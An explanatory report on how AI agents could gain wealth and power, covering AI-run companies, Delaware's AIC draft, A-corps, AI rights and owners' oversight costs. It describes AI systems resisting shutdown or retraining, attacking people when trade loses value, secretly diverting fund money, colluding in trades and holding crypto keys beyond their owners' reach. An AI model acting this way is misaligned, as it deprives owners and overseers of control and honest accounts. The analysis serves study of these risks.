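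Traders can profit from collusion without predicting better. The two traders in the example have the same forecast whether they collude or compete, but they earn more when they collude because they trade less on it. Speed can also be profitable without better forecasts, since an arbitrage program only has to be first. AI systems could therefore gain wealth from people by trading even if they never forecast better than the market. If they gained it by colluding, prices would become less accurate as the systems grew richer. In the example, a share worth $112 costs $106 when the traders collude and $108 when they compete.

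## Who controls the wealth that AI agents manage

No major economy lets an AI system own the money it makes by trading. But the legal owners don't always decide what happens to their money, and people are handing more of those decisions to AI agents. Some lawmakers also want to allow companies run by an AI.

### What an AI can own today

AI systems are not legal persons, so they cannot own property, sign contracts or go to court in their own names, as people and companies can. The European Parliament suggested in 2017 that advanced robots might one day become "electronic persons", but the EU never passed such a law. *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) counts at least four American states that explicitly prohibit AI personhood. *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026) reports on a similar proposal in Kentucky, which would also stop people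 from using AI to avoid criminal liability.

Courts can hold a company to what its AI says. *Principals* (D'Souza, 2026) describes a case in which Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline refused to pay. A Canadian tribunal said that the airline was in effect treating the chatbot as "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". It rejected that idea and ordered the airline to pay.

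The law is less clear about who can run a company. A Delaware corporation must have human directors, and a British company needs at least one. The members of an American limited liability company (LLC) can write most of its rules themselves. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that someone could form an LLC, bind it to follow a program's decisions and then give up their membership, leaving the program in charge of a company with no owner. Courts might not accept this, and in many states an LLC dissolves if it has no member for 90 days.

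Cryptocurrency lets an agent hold money without a bank. Anyone with a wallet's private key, a long secret number, can spend the money in it, and the network doesn't check whether a person or a program used the key. An agent with a key could receive payments and rent the computers it runs on. It still wouldn't legally own the money, but if nobody else had the key, a court would struggle to take the money back.

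Owners can avoid this by keeping a copy of the key or using a wallet that needs two keys for large payments. Exchanges that turn cryptocurrency into dollars usually check their customers' identities, and the issuers of the largest dollar-backed tokens can freeze them. An agent therefore gets the most freedom from a wallet when it can do all its business in cryptocurrency.

### Delaware's plan for companies run by AI

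More than two thirds of Fortune 500 companies have their legal home in Delaware. The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft bill from June, would create the artificial intelligence company, or AIC. An AI agent would manage the company, which would own property in its own name.

An AIC would have exactly one owner, either a person or an ordinary Delaware company. The owner would choose the agent and receive the profits, and would have to be able to shut the agent down. One AIC couldn't own another, which would prevent chains of AI-run companies. But because ordinary companies could own AICs, there could still be several companies between the agent and any human.

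The owner wouldn't have to pay the AIC's debts unless the owner had underfunded it or used it for fraud or deliberate lawbreaking. The state would set a minimum for the AIC's capital. If the minimum were $100,000, an AIC with debts of $400,000 would need assets of more than $500,000, including at least $100,000 in cash or something close to it. Because it is hard to prove what an AI meant to do, the draft presumes that the agent intended its actions and any consequences that a sensible person would have foreseen.

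Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, argue that AI-run businesses are already possible because the law in several states doesn't clearly prevent them, and that a ban would drive them offshore. They propose a 30-month test in which officials could suspend any AIC, and AICs could not do banking. John Nay runs Norm Ai, the company leading the project, and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State. Stan (2026), in *Delaware AIC*, points out that Patibanda-Sanchez would also run the test.

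In October, the chairman of the House Oversight Committee asked Delaware's governor for documents about the state's plan to let AI agents run companies (TechSpot, *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies*, 2026). *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) reports that nobody had introduced the bill by November 19 and that it would keep many of the test's records from the public. In May, Argentina's president sent the country's Senate a draft law for AI-operated companies (PYMNTS, *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss*, 2026).

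An AI can already do much of this work without a new law. According to Quinn, an agent called Luna sets prices, chooses stock and hires staff at a shop in San Francisco. In Means's terms for American corporations, Luna manages the shop, but whoever can replace Luna controls it. Under the Delaware draft, a human or a company could still dismiss the AI manager.

### Companies that would hold assets for AI

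*How to Count AIs* proposes a permanent form of AI-run company, the algorithmic corporation or "A-corp", meant to address cases where someone harmed by AI agents has nobody to sue. For example, an assistant might start 17 copies of itself, consult another company's model and delegate work to cheaper agents, most of which no longer exist by the time anyone discovers that something went wrong.

A person would register an A-corp, put money into it and appear in public records as its owner. The owner would give an AI manager a digital master key, which the manager could use to issue limited keys to other agents. One agent might inspect accounts but not spend money, while another could approve purchases of up to $100. Banks and suppliers would check the key before each transaction. Anything an agent did with a valid key would legally count as the A-corp's action, so the A-corp couldn't avoid liability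 by blaming the agent.

The proposal assumes that AI agents need money and computing power to achieve almost any goal, so even an agent that cared nothing about the law would have a reason to avoid fines. A-corps that gave keys to agents with conflicting goals would tend to waste their money and fail, so those that lasted would pursue consistent goals.

This is close to Alchian's argument about firms, and it has the same limitation. It explains why surviving A-corps would have consistent goals, but those goals may differ from their owners' goals. Owners who noticed a difference would have a good deal of power, because they could withdraw their money and close the company.

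In work presented in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026), Claudio Zucca objects that AI companies would cost almost nothing to create, so an owner could divide one business among many of them. If a business with $1 million in capital causes $500,000 of harm, the victim can recover the full amount, but if the owner has split it into 100 companies with $10,000 each, the victim may recover only $10,000. *How to Count AIs* argues that registration and capital requirements would discourage this, and that courts could make owners pay if they abused the system.

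The other problem is that many companies would use the same model. An insurer that covers 1,000 independent companies, each with a 1% annual chance of causing an accident, can plan for about ten claims a year. If a defect in the model affects all of them, the insurer could face 1,000 claims at once. Zucca argues that the developer is best placed to prevent such defects but currently bears little of their cost.

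*How to Count AIs* also considers the objection that A-corps would gradually disempower people by accumulating wealth. It replies that without A-corps, the profits from automation might go to a few AI companies instead. Governments could tax A-corps and give the money to people. High taxes might discourage AI less than they discourage human workers, who can choose leisure instead. Voters could also keep A-corps out of critical industries or let them grow only if they had a good safety record.

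That reply is persuasive about inequality, because governments can tax a company they can identify more easily than an anonymous group of agents. It is weaker on disempowerment, because it assumes that voters could still impose these rules on an economy that no longer needed their work.

### The case for giving AI economic rights

Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, two of the three people behind the A-corp proposal, go further in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), arguing that people would be safer if AI systems could own property, make contracts and sue. They worry that people would want to shut down or retrain capable AI systems whose goals differ from ours, and that those systems would have reason to resist.

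The table illustrates the argument with made-up numbers. Each number is what one side gets, and the situation is the same for both sides.

| | The other side is peaceful | The other side attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Be peaceful, without trade | 3 | 0 |
| Be peaceful, with trade | 5 | 0 |
| Attack | 4 | 1 |

Without trade, each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does, so both attack and each gets a payoff of 1. If they can trade, peace gives each side 5, and neither gains by attacking a peaceful partner. Long-term trade requires that each side can keep what it earns and enforce its contracts, which is why Salib and Goldstein focus on these rights.

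Even with trade, each side should attack if it expects the other to. The argument also depends on people having something worth buying. If machines could do nearly everything more cheaply, trade with people might raise the value of peace from 3 to only 3.1, and AI systems would again do better by attacking. Korinek's model suggests that this could happen as machines become more productive.

Economic rights would also let AI systems keep what they earned, so those that forecast accurately could become rich without disobeying an owner. Hoel and Aguirre consider almost any rights for AI a slippery slope, including allowing companies without people. They want AI systems to be registered, to stay under human control, and to make decisions in a form that a court can read.

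### How much people delegate

Most agents that handle money act for a person who gives them access to an account. Hindustan Times' *The AI shift turning everyday investors into mini quant funds* (2026) reports that Americans are using AI to write trading algorithms and handing stock portfolios to agents. The broker Robinhood also offers agents. Advisor Perspectives' *Robinhood’s AI Agents Won’t Help You Beat the Market* (2026) notes that most people who trade individual stocks lose money or do worse than the market. An agent could help them by trading less, but it could also make frequent trading easier.

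Personal agents can also spend money. OpenAI's Dots can make purchases through accounts that users connect. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...* (Fortune, 2026) reports that on December 2 OpenAI opened Dots to subscribers who pay $20 a month. Mark Zuckerberg said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Meta's rival agent, Muse, within a month and a half (CNA, *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*, 2026). That is about one in 40 people in the two countries, though many of these users may never let Muse buy anything.

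Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity*, expect people to delegate when an agent makes better decisions than they would, or similar ones with much less effort. Delegation also depends on how easily people can explain what they want. A person selling a house mainly wants a high price and a quick sale. A buyer may care about the commute, the schools, the neighbours and many other things, so an agent is more likely to make the wrong choice for the buyer.

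By this reasoning, investing should be fairly easy to delegate. "Earn as much as you can without risking more than a fifth of my savings" is a short instruction that covers most of what many savers want. But it doesn't specify how the agent should vote at shareholder meetings or which industries it should help build, so the agent makes those choices by default.

### When owners keep control

An owner has real control over an agent if they can understand what it does, override its decisions and withdraw their money. Understanding is the most expensive of the three. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 trades a day and a person needs two minutes to check each one. Checking them all would take 33 hours a day, or just over four full-time reviewers. At $150,000 a year each, they would cost about $625,000 a year.

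For a fund with $1 billion, this cost is about 0.06% of assets a year. If rivals earned the same returns without any checks, the fund would take about 1,100 years to fall to half their size. A fund with $10 million would pay more than 6% a year and fall to half their size in about 11 years. Competition would therefore put much more pressure on small owners than on large ones to stop checking.

Small owners can save money by setting limits instead of checking every trade. A rule that the agent must ask before staking more than 1% of the account costs almost nothing if such trades are rare. Shahidi and colleagues regard knowing when to defer to the owner as one of the main challenges in designing agents. But limits don't catch harm that builds up through small transactions.

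The right to withdraw money is also easy to keep, but an owner has to know when to use it. Suppose an agent secretly diverts $1 million a year, or 0.1%, from a $1 billion fund whose returns have an annual volatility of 15%. Looking only at returns, the owner would need 22,500 years of data to estimate the average return to within 0.1 percentage points. An auditor with full transaction records might find the missing money in an afternoon. Good records therefore do more to keep owners in control than the ability to watch every decision.

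Owners also need other agents to choose from. Shahidi and colleagues expect that if providers must build their own underlying models to offer successful agents, a few companies may dominate the market. An owner who dismissed one agent might then have to hire another with the same faults. Discretion over the money might pass to the company that trains the agents, but not to the AI itself.

### Votes without ownership

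Large asset managers already have a lot of power over companies they don't own. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street run index funds for millions of savers, who receive the returns, but the managers usually cast the votes attached to the shares. The legal scholars Lucian Bebchuk and Scott Hirst estimated in 2019 that the three firms held about 20% of the shares in large American companies and cast about 25% of the votes. Their share of the votes is larger because many other shareholders don't vote.

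These votes can decide who runs a company. In 2021, the investment firm Engine No. 1 held only about 0.02% of ExxonMobil's shares but won three seats on its board because the big asset managers supported some of its candidates.

Asset managers have little financial reason to vote carefully. Suppose a manager holds $1 billion of a company's shares for its clients and charges them 0.05% a year. If careful voting raised the value of the shares by 1%, the clients would gain $10 million and the manager would earn an extra $5,000 a year. Managers therefore have a reason to leave this work to others, such as the proxy advisers that recommend how to vote. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in January 2026 that JPMorgan's asset management business would stop using these advisers and analyse American shareholder votes with its own AI system.

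An AI system could gain the same kind of influence without owning anything or forecasting well. If investors with a quarter of the votes at most companies followed one model's recommendations, a change to the model could lead them to replace directors across the economy. But people can limit such power. Asset managers, for example, owe legal duties to their clients, and some have begun to let clients choose how to vote. The savers whose money they manage have wealth but little control, like the investors in Means's railroads, which suggests that owning wealth wouldn't automatically give AI control either.

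### What stands between wealth and power

Depending on its design, a tax can slow or stop the growth of a fortune's share of total wealth. Suppose one fund earns 7% a year and everyone else earns 5%. A 30% tax on everyone's returns reduces the difference from 2 percentage points to 1.4, so the fund's share still grows, but more slowly. An annual tax of about 2% on the fund's wealth alone would instead stop its share from growing.

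Competition law would do less to limit the wealth an AI-run fund could accumulate. Governments can block mergers and punish companies that abuse a dominant position, but American courts have long accepted monopolies that result from superior skill. A fund that grew only by investing well and reinvesting its profits might never break these laws.

Financial regulation deals more directly with automated traders. American brokers must set automatic limits on the orders their customers can send, and European firms that trade by algorithm must be able to cancel all their orders at once. American investors generally have to disclose a stake of more than 5% in a listed company, whether they hold it alone or with others they have agreed to act with. If 100 people's agents ran on the same model and each bought 1% of the shares available in various companies, they might act alike without any agreement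 that would require disclosure.

Voting gives people power that doesn't depend on their wealth. A billionaire gets one vote like any other voter, and AI systems can't vote. But money still influences elections, and American companies can spend unlimited amounts on independent political advertising. Whether AI-run companies have the same right could matter more than how well they trade.

Kulveit and colleagues reply that these protections depend on governments needing their citizens. States rely on people to pay taxes, run public services and fight wars, which gives people leverage even between elections. If AI did the work and AI companies paid most of the taxes, officials would have less reason to listen to anyone else. The researchers compare this to countries that depend on oil revenue, where governments are often less accountable to their citizens.

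Norway earns a great deal from oil and is still a strong democracy, so a government doesn't have to ignore its citizens just because it could manage without their taxes. Norway already had strong democratic institutions when it found the oil. It also still needs Norwegians as officials, police officers and soldiers, while a fully automated state would not need people for these jobs. Norway's example is therefore encouraging about taxes, but it is weak evidence about what would happen if governments no longer needed people's work.

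### Where the income goes now

The income from AI currently goes to companies, and much of it ends up with chip makers. Nvidia had quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion and net income of $65.3 billion, or 56% of revenue, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026).

Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, mainly because of expensive short-term computing contracts (Fortune, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...*). It had also committed to spend about $895 billion in the coming years, mostly on computing and infrastructure.

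These figures fit Growiec and colleagues' prediction that the owners of physical capital will earn more than the owners of AI software, though a temporary shortage of chips could produce the same pattern. The profits belong to shareholders, including people who hold index funds.

### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026, AI leaders argued in public about whether people should ever hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI. *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (Axios, 2026) reported on November 25 that some Anthropic employees think humanity will do this and in many cases should. It also cited past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about handing life-critical decisions to AI. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke in favour of keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic.

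Anthropic responded that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favours surrendering human free will, and said that AI should remain subject to democratic processes. He distinguished between AI governing society and AI completing a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report, according to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026).

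All three leaders publicly endorsed human control, so their statements were closer than the headlines suggested. Meta and OpenAI also sell agents that can make purchases without asking for approval each time, so none of the three companies opposes delegation in general.

Amodei's distinction is harder to apply to investment than to driving. An agent that buys shares for one saver is completing a task. If similar agents invested most people's savings, their purchases would help determine which companies could raise money and what got built, even though each saver had given up control only of their own account.
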